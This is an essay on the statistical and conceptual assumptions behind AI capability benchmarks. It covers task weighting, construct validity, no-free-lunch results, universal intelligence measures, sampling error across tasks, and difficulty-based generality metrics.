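# Generality, fixed task sets and latent ability: three assumptions behind measuring AI capability

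## What a capability evaluation assumes

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Usually an evaluator gives the system questions or problems with known answers, calculates the share it gets right, and compares that share with other systems' results. The set of questions and its scoring rule together make up a benchmark. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and follow instructions. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. Regulators use them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

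These readers usually want to know how capable the system is, and inferring that from a score requires assumptions. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, November 2025) names three of them: generality, stability and realism.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 arithmetic questions correctly. The 80% score describes only how that model did on those 500 questions, asked in that way. Any wider conclusion also depends on assumptions, however carefully the evaluator measured. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion.

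The smallest inference from a test score is to how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this inference: the questions must be independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them; they must be independent random draws from a single population of questions; and there must be enough of them. If all three hold, the margin of error can be calculated with ordinary statistics. For example, if a model scores 80% on 500 questions, its true success rate on that population is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 80%.

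A model that scores well on a benchmark may do worse on similar questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports that scores dropped significantly on a fresh set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. The likely reason is contamination, where the training data includes benchmark questions or close variants of them.

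Some conclusions go further beyond a test score than others. Salaudeen and colleagues consider two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The other is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. They call accuracy on the textbook questions a criterion, meaning something an evaluator can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that an evaluator can only infer. The olympiad score may support the first claim fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence for the second and may hardly support it at all.

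A test score also depends on how hard the questions are. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that both may be poor if the questions were trivially easy. Two systems that each score 99% may also differ a good deal on harder questions that the test left out. Burden distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports results on the test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which is meant to measure a property of the system. For a maze-solving program, the percentage of mazes solved is a measure of performance, and the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve is a measure of capability. Replacing easy mazes with hard ones would change the percentage but should not change the maximum size.

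Burden prefers the second kind because evaluation is for prediction, especially of how a system will behave in use. It is also harder, since the evaluator has to know how each problem's demands affect success. Much of the field skips this work. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, although a person who wants help with a tax return cares whether the system can do mathematics, not how it scored on a particular mathematics test.

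### Tasks, scores and weights

A task is a kind of problem on which an evaluator can score a system's success, such as translating a paragraph. An item is one question within a task, such as translating a particular paragraph into a particular language. (Burden calls items "instances".) In Dhar and colleagues' formal setup, $T$ is the set of all tasks of interest, which may be infinite. The weighting $Q$ over $T$ is a set of probabilities, adding up to 1, that determine how much each task counts. For a model $M$ and a task $t$, $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance on that task, from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success).

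No one observes $f_M(t)$ directly. An evaluator tries a finite number of items and takes the average as an estimate. Doing this for several models and several tasks fills in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task. Here is an invented one, with the estimation error left out:

| Model | Arithmetic | Translation | Coding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
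| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

C scores higher than B in every column, so no weighting of these four tasks can put B ahead of C. Whether A or C ranks as more capable depends on the weights, and the table contains no information about which weights are right. A weighted average multiplies each score by the weight of its task and adds up the results. With a weight of one quarter on each task, C gets about 0.69 and A gets 0.55. If only arithmetic and translation count, at one half each, A gets 0.90 and C gets 0.75.

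C's lead over B is also limited to four tasks. "Most capable" suggests a wider lead, but B might do better on a fifth task, such as summarising legal documents. The four results show that C is more capable in general only if the four tasks are representative of tasks that nobody has tested.

The pattern in A's row might come from two abilities, one strong and one weak, or it might just as well come from training data that happened to be full of sums and translations. Evaluators look for such patterns using correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together from model to model. In this table, arithmetic and translation correlate at 0.95, while arithmetic and coding correlate at −0.56. Three models are far too few to support any conclusion, and even with hundreds of models, a high correlation would not show why the columns move together.

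Real evaluators also have to choose weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, published the weights for version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June 2026. That version averaged ten evaluations, with a weight of 20% for GDPval-AA, which tests AI agents on long pieces of work, and 6% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and no longer includes GDPval-AA or GPQA. A model's index score can therefore change between versions even if the model is unchanged.

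### The three assumptions

Each gap in the example corresponds to one of the assumptions that Dhar and colleagues identified by asking what people take for granted when they call one language model more intelligent than another. They asked this partly because models that do well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract pattern puzzles, do not always do well on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. The assumptions matter just as much when people call one model more capable than another.

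Generality is the assumption that what matters is how well a system performs across many kinds of task. Stability, or task-set stability, is the assumption that one fixed set of tasks represents capability now and will continue to. Realism, or the latent-ability assumption, is that scores on different tasks reflect one or a few underlying properties of the system, which are "latent" because nobody observes them directly. Dhar and colleagues call this "intelligence", though their formal version allows several numbers and so more than one ability. They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

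The three assumptions are different kinds of claims, so they need different kinds of support. Generality is a claim about what is worth measuring, so no experiment could refute it. A hospital that wants a system only for reading X-rays can reasonably reject the assumption for its own purposes. One can still ask whether breadth serves the evaluation's purpose and whose weighting $Q$ the evaluator used.

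Task-set stability is a fairly ordinary empirical claim about sampling. Evaluators can test it by drawing other tasks, or waiting a year, and seeing whether the models rank in the same order.

The latent-ability assumption explains a model's scores as the product of an underlying ability. A good fit to the data does not establish this, because other explanations may fit equally well. It is also the assumption people most easily make without noticing, since the phrase "the model's reasoning ability" already implies that the model has such an ability.

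### Construct validity

Psychologists met these problems long before AI researchers did. They too use scores on particular questions, in intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, to draw conclusions about something nobody can see. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The term comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes their view that the issue arises whenever someone interprets a test as measuring an attribute that is not "operationally defined", meaning that no agreed measuring procedure defines it. Reasoning is one such attribute, since it has no equivalent of the ruler we use for length.

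Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid in this sense. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Cronbach and Meehl's own account requires less. A theory specifies how the property should relate to other properties and to observable results (the "nomological network" of the title), and the test is valid to the extent that its scores fit those relations. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane apply validity to the interpretation of scores, which must be supported by enough evidence for the use in question.

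Only the causal account requires the latent-ability assumption. An evaluator can therefore demand evidence of construct validity without believing that a language model contains anything that corresponds to the word "reasoning". Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it is currently hard to defend the claim that such properties exist inside the models.

One check is whether tests of the same property agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other properties. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this check to scores from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, excluded eight that no longer separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, and correlated the model rankings for every remaining pair. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge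 benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Either these benchmarks fail to distinguish reasoning from knowledge, or the models that reason well are also the ones that know a lot, and the correlations do not show which.

Other results raise doubts about what the benchmarks measure. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject did (0.138). So two benchmarks may correlate partly because both offer multiple-choice answers, or because both use a language model as the judge. The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, also correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is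 that the text gives no way to know. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

### What benchmark papers report

Desai and colleagues tested benchmarks that had already been built, while Bean and colleagues asked how far developers argue for the validity of their benchmarks. Bean's team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 by hand. That left 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

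The reviewers asked what property each paper set out to measure, which tasks it used as proxies for that property, and how it scored the answers. In GSM8K, for instance, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about two papers in five had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar properties. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the other papers cannot easily tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

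The 53.4% figure is, if anything, generous, because the reviewers counted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Such suggestions are arguments for validity, not tests of it. The figures are also approximate. One main reviewer coded most papers, and on the 46 that two people read, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 after correcting for chance. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A benchmark may still be valid if its paper doesn't argue for its validity, but readers then have to work out the argument themselves.

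Researchers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they used only data that was readily available, and in another 27.0% they did so in part, while 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, where language models have struggled.

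## Generality as average performance over many tasks

In its simplest form, generality is a weighted average of scores. Dhar and colleagues define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over the tasks of interest:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

To read the formula, imagine picking a task $t$ at random with the probabilities in $Q$, noting the model's true score $f_M(t)$ on it, and averaging over very many such picks. With a finite list of tasks, this is an ordinary weighted average. The definition assumes no fixed benchmark and no ability inside the model, but it does need a $Q$. Here is $E_G$ for the three invented models, under two sets of weights:

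| Weights for arithmetic, translation, coding, planning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6875 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.725 |

The order of A and C depends on the weights. If the two tasks in each pair have equal weight, A overtakes C once arithmetic and translation together carry more than about 74% of the total weight. A and B tie under equal weights because an average doesn't measure how evenly a model performs across tasks, which is a separate sense of generality.

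Dhar and colleagues say that an evaluator needs only a "diverse and representative sample of tasks". But a sample can only be representative of some $Q$, and they do not say where $Q$ comes from.

### Equal weight for every possible problem

Weighting all problems equally doesn't work as a way to compare learning systems, because every system then gets the same average score. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s.

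Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with breakfast. Each morning someone predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible prediction rules, since a rule must give an answer for each of seven possible pasts (one with no days yet, two with one day, four with two). Every one of these rules is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one. It makes one mistake in three of the histories and two mistakes in the other three. With equal weights, the average error is therefore

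$$\frac{0 + 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{8} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This holds both for a rule that predicts the past will continue and for one that predicts the opposite. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) similarly points out that a general-purpose classifier that does moderately well on all kinds of data does no better, on average over all possible data, than any other classifier.

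The general theorem has the same form as $E_G$. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the inner product of two vectors governs a learning algorithm's performance, and each vector has one entry for every possible problem. One vector describes the algorithm, like a row of the score matrix, and the other describes how likely each problem is, like a row of weights.

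The theorems do not show that real systems are equally capable. Of the histories that begin with two tasty mornings, exactly half have a tasty third, so under equal weights the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weighting has no good motivation and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. I think the lesson for evaluation is that one system can be more general than another only relative to weights that favour some problems, which is a narrower claim than "all algorithms are equivalent".

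### Weighting by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known weighting of all problems in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework an agent $\pi$ acts in an environment $\mu$, which responds with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one environment, and guessing the result of coin tosses is another. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale that cannot exceed 1. Since there are infinitely many environments, equal weights are mathematically impossible, so Legg and Hutter weight by simplicity:

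$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. The formula has the same form as $E_G$, with $V_\mu^\pi$ replacing $f_M(t)$ and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ replacing $Q$, but these weights add up to at most 1 instead of exactly 1.

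Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard preferring the simpler explanation as part of intelligence, and their weights give higher scores to agents that do so. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that the no-free-lunch tie also disappears under a weighting of this kind, with some algorithms better than others on average.

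The measure gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that only played chess. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the average, and Deep Blue fails at every other task. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions led to reward would score higher.

No algorithm can compute $K$ exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it. The more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a shift of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

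Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They described an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and gives full reward forever if it doesn't. On a suitable reference machine, this one environment has 99.9% of the weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Another reference machine can be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

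Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and there is a little evidence that results are more stable with ordinary ones. For *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple machine, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. However, they tried only one basic machine, and nobody has found a rule for telling natural machines from contrived ones. Even if we require a short translation to some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares the problem to asking which properties a programming language should have, regardless of anyone's taste.

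Simplicity weighting therefore still requires someone to choose $Q$, by choosing a reference machine. Even if everyone agreed on the machine, the weights would not reflect whether anybody needs a task done.

### Weighting by use or value

For a deployed system, the obvious way to weight tasks is by the work it does. Burden notes that a distribution over problems may reflect how often each arises or deliberately emphasize the important ones. These two weightings can differ a good deal. A translation office, for example, might handle hundreds of routine letters for every contract, yet lose far more money from a mistake in a contract than from one in a letter.

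Weights based on use also depend on who the users are. On Arena (formerly LMArena), a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site fits a ranking to the votes, so the mix of users and prompts sets the weights. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) took about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages and fitted separate rankings to groups of votes. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average when only votes in one language family were counted. Grok-4, one of those five, came last in the ranking from votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

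Language mattered much more than task. Rankings for a single task, such as coding or creative writing, predicted votes barely better than the overall ranking did, although some combinations of language and task had a different top model. The most extreme shifts may be partly noise. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, and in some groups many pairs of models were never compared. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they used to produce it. But random groups of votes gave much less distinct rankings than language groups did, so noise is unlikely to explain the shifts fully.

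Other rankings barely change when the weights do. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online store, gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. The top four of seven models kept their places when the weight on reliability was doubled at the expense of business results, and also when only business results counted. The fifth and sixth models, which had close scores, swapped places under the heavier weight on reliability, but no others moved. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, GPT-5.4 stayed first under every alternative weighting of the marking criteria. These weights apply to parts of a score and not to separate tasks, but the results look more like C's secure lead over B than like the contest between A and C.

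An evaluator can find out which case applies without choosing one $Q$. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models across all possible task weights and reports a standard error for the difference. For A and C, a plot of this difference would show the switch at 74%, and a buyer could see which side of it their own work falls on.

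Many evaluators give every benchmark the same weight. This is also a choice of $Q$, and the resulting $Q$ depends on how the list of benchmarks was compiled. If a list has five mathematics benchmarks and one translation benchmark, mathematics counts five times as much as translation. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that benchmarks, unlike voters in an election, have no claim to equal treatment.

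*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tested how duplicates affect model rankings, using 148 benchmarks with developer-reported scores. Lin and Lin listed some benchmarks again with identical scores, which added no information. With equal weights, models moved 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the movement to 0.63 places. The adjustment reduces the effect of duplicates, but the two methods predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit about equally well, so the study doesn't show that the adjusted weights are closer to the right ones.

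A scoring rule can also give tasks weights that nobody chose. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in speeding up software, uses a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. A score near zero has a very large reciprocal. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that an agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum of reciprocals. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up 33.6%. Because the effective weights differ between agents, the result is not $E_G$ for any fixed $Q$, though penalising near-total failures may be sensible.

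### Estimating the average from a sample of tasks

Even if evaluators agree on $Q$, they can't test a model on every task. Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ tasks independently from $Q$, tries $m$ items from each, and averages the results. This estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The model may be better or worse at the chosen tasks than it is on average across $Q$, and its score on the chosen items may be higher or lower than its average on those tasks.

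Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the model's true scores from task to task, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its results from item to item within a task. The measured score on one task varies around $E_G$ with variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m$, since averaging $m$ items divides only the item part by $m$. Averaging $n$ independent tasks then divides everything by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{E}_G) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}$$

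Adding items to each task shrinks only the second term. If $\tau = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ (the largest value possible for items marked right or wrong), ten tasks of 1,000 items each give a variance of $0.004 + 0.000025$, or a standard error of about 0.063. Treating the 10,000 items as independent draws from a single pool would give a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$. The 95% margins of error are about 12 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively.

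The same 10,000 items tell the evaluator far more if they come from more tasks:

| Tasks | Items per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.008 |

With these values, the two terms are equal at about six items per task. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the choice of tasks.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same formula for repeated attempts at a task. They simulated an agent making 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Pooling all 400 attempts did not change the agent's average success rate of 0.4825, but it gave a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073.

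Real evaluations show the same pattern. *L2-Bench* (2026) ran models three times on each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, and differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the total variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculated standard errors for two popular benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. Allowing for the groups made the standard error up to slightly over three times as large.

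A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because both are tested on the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on 104 booking tasks. Its success rate rose from 0.534 to 0.627, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.035, but the standard error of the improvement was only 0.011. Tasks that were hard before training mostly stayed hard, so the variation in difficulty between tasks largely cancelled out of the comparison.

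The gain is smaller for models with different strengths than for two versions of one model, which are unusually alike. In the invented table, C leads both A and B by 0.1375 under equal weights. If the four tasks were random draws from $Q$, the standard error would be about 0.04 for C's lead over B and about 0.17 for its lead over A. Four tasks are too few to estimate either standard error reliably, but C's lead over A could easily vanish with four other tasks.

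### The error rate in Dhar and colleagues' theorem

Dhar and colleagues support generality with a theorem about this kind of estimate. They conclude that when a system is tested on $n$ tasks with $m$ samples each, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nm}$. By that rule, ten tasks with 1,000 samples each would be as informative as 10,000 tasks with one sample each.

Their own proof does not support this rate. It first splits the error into a part within tasks and a part across tasks, as above. Equation 12 then limits the total error to the order of

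$$\sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(n/\delta)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ reflects the complexity of the class of models and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The second term is the across-task error, and it does not contain $m$. Two equations later, in equation 14, the limit has become

$$\sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(1/\delta)}{nm}}$$

The across-task term no longer appears, though no step in the proof removes it. The paper's appendix derives the two-part limit again, with both terms.

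As $m$ grows without limit, Equation 14 goes to zero even for $n = 1$. This wrongly implies that unlimited testing on arithmetic alone would be enough to determine a model's average performance over all tasks, including translation and coding. Equation 13, the paper's limit for testing on a single task, has the same problem, as does the proof of a second theorem, which restates the result for accuracy.

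The standard error does still fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, if the number of items per task is fixed. With the values used above, one task of 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.201, and ten such tasks give 0.063, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Dhar and colleagues are right that testing on more tasks gives a better estimate, and the correction strengthens their case for breadth because extra items cannot replace extra tasks.

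The rate $1/\sqrt{nm}$ does hold in two situations. In the first, the model does equally well on every task, so $\tau = 0$, but then a single task would be enough. In the second, the evaluator wants only the average over the $n$ chosen tasks. Milletarì and Kundu likewise point out that more attempts can make the estimate of the average on a fixed benchmark as precise as one likes, but don't reduce the uncertainty about untested tasks. Treating the average on a fixed benchmark as the model's capability would again assume task-set stability, which Dhar and colleagues want to avoid.

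Measuring generality therefore takes more testing than the theorem implies. With $\tau = 0.2$, getting a standard error of 0.01 requires at least 400 tasks drawn independently from $Q$, however many items each contains. Nine tasks, the number of evaluations in the current Artificial Analysis index, would give a standard error of about 0.067 even if they were random draws.

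## Generality as evenness across difficulty and as learning new tasks

Models A and B in the invented table both average 0.55, but B scores the same on every task, while A scores high on arithmetic and translation and low on coding and planning. Whether B's even scores make it the more general model depends on how hard the four tasks are, which the table doesn't show. If coding and planning are the harder tasks, A does well until the work becomes difficult. If they are the easier ones, A fails at simple work and succeeds at hard work, so its user has little idea what to trust it with.

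Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call a system fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. They give an example much like A and B, with two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. One agent's scores vary far less from task to task (a variance of 0.016 against 0.203). However, the results on individual items show that this steadier agent fails everything in one domain, including the easy items, while the other is reliable on easy items and does much worse on harder ones. By their definition, the agent with the more variable scores is the more general.

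### The agent-characteristic curve

Suppose every item has a known difficulty $h$, and let $\psi(h)$ be a system's average success on items of that difficulty. Plotting $\psi(h)$ against $h$ gives the agent-characteristic curve, which usually falls from left to right. Capability is the area under it:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Since $\psi$ is a proportion, the area has the same units as difficulty. A program that solves every maze up to size 12 and none beyond has a capability of 12.

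Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a single step, with complete success up to some point and none after it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first define the spread $S$, and then take generality $\Gamma$ as its reciprocal:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

For a perfect step at difficulty $c$, the capability $\Psi$ is $c$ and $M$ is $c^2/2$, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Moving a success from an easy item to a harder one raises $M$ without changing $\Psi$, so the spread grows. If the chance of success falls with difficulty along a cumulative normal curve, the spread equals the standard deviation of that normal distribution.

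To apply this to A and B, let difficulty run from 0 to 4, with each task taking up one unit:

| Model and order of difficulty | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if arithmetic and translation are easiest | 2.2 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| B, in any order | 2.2 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| A, if coding and planning are easiest | 2.2 | 2.60 | 0.38 |

B's even scores put it in the middle. A model that succeeds 55% of the time at every difficulty level is hard to rely on, because knowing that an item is easy doesn't help predict whether the model will get it right.

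The curve doesn't show which kinds of items a system solves. A system that always solves arithmetic items and never solves translation items can have the same flat curve as one that solves a random half of each. A large spread shows that success doesn't follow difficulty, but not which domain is responsible. Because a system that solves only the most trivial items can have infinite generality, a generality score means little unless capability is reported with it.

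### The spread formula in Dhar and colleagues' paper

Dhar and colleagues use these curves to argue that evaluation needs generality. They point out that two systems with the same average can have different curves, so the average alone cannot distinguish them or predict how they will do when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. This is a good argument, but it also counts against their own $E_G$, which is an average. They use "generality" for both $E_G$ and the reciprocal of spread, which can rank systems differently.

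Their formula for spread (equation 6) also differs from the original, although a footnote says that it follows the 2021 paper:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,(h - \bar{h})^2\,dh$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the items the system solves. The formula measures how widely the successes are scattered around their own average, which is not the same as how far the curve departs from a step. For a system that solves everything up to $c$ and nothing beyond, $\bar{h}$ is $c/2$ and the integral comes to $c^3/12$. A system therefore looks less general the more it can do:

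| Difficulties solved | $S^2$, Dhar and colleagues | Generality | $S^2$, 2021 original | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0 | infinite |
| 0 to 4 | 5.33 | 0.43 | 0 | infinite |
| 0 to 8 | 42.67 | 0.15 | 0 | infinite |
| 10 to 12 only | 0.67 | 1.22 | 40 | 0.16 |

The last row shows a second fault. A system that fails every item easier than 10 gets the same score as one that solves exactly the easiest items, even though Dhar and colleagues say a small spread indicates success on the easier part of the range. Dividing the integral by the area under the curve, as in an ordinary variance, would not help, because the result for a step would be $c^2/12$, which still grows with capability.

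The original formula does not penalise capability in this way. A step curve has zero spread wherever the step falls. More generally, if a system's whole curve moves $k$ units to the right, with complete success on the easiest $k$ units, its capability rises by $k$ and its spread stays the same. Dhar and colleagues could adopt the original formula and still argue that the shape of the curve matters. But they could not rely on $\Gamma$ alone, because it is infinite in each of the first three rows, and only capability separates those systems.

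### Results for humans, animals and machines

To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. A perfect step scores 1, success unrelated to difficulty scores 0, and a system that solves only the hardest items scores −1. Some of their results were:

| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
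| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the letter-series test, the subject continues or completes a sequence of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed the pattern they were written for but missed easy series that followed a different one. The rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones, and the number of earlier smells hardly affected their success. This fits poorly with the usual interpretation of the task, in which a rat succeeds until its working memory is full and then fails.

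Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. Their evidence is fairly thin. On one benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. The object recognition test covered a narrow range of difficulty, which alone may have produced the correlation of 0.92. None of the machines was a large language model, so the results don't show how general current systems are.

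They do give some evidence on whether systems become less general as they become more capable. Across 13 analyses, the correlation between generality and capability was mostly positive or close to zero. The clearest exception was a correlation of −0.32 among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, but it depended on the difficulty scale, which counted a flower as hard if the flowers most like it belonged to other species. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation became 0.11, and a different program came out as the most general.

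### Where a difficulty scale could come from

A curve for a whole range of tasks needs one scale on which a translation item and a coding item can be equally hard. The spacing of that scale matters as well as the order, because capability is the area under the curve. A and B tie when coding and planning each take up one unit of difficulty, but if each took up four, B's capability would be 5.5 and A's 3.4. Choosing a scale is therefore partly choosing weights, which raises the problem of where $Q$ comes from in another form. Each level of difficulty also needs weights to set how much its coding items count relative to its translation items.

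One possible way to measure a task's difficulty is by the resources it requires. An evaluator can count the steps in a maze or the smells a rat must remember without testing anyone first. The difficulty scale for letter series came from a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity that counts both the length of the program and the computation needed. It predicted fairly well what people found hard, and the human subjects had a mean generality of 0.45. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that a measure of this kind will eventually cover all tasks, but there is no obvious way yet to convert between steps in a maze and smells remembered.

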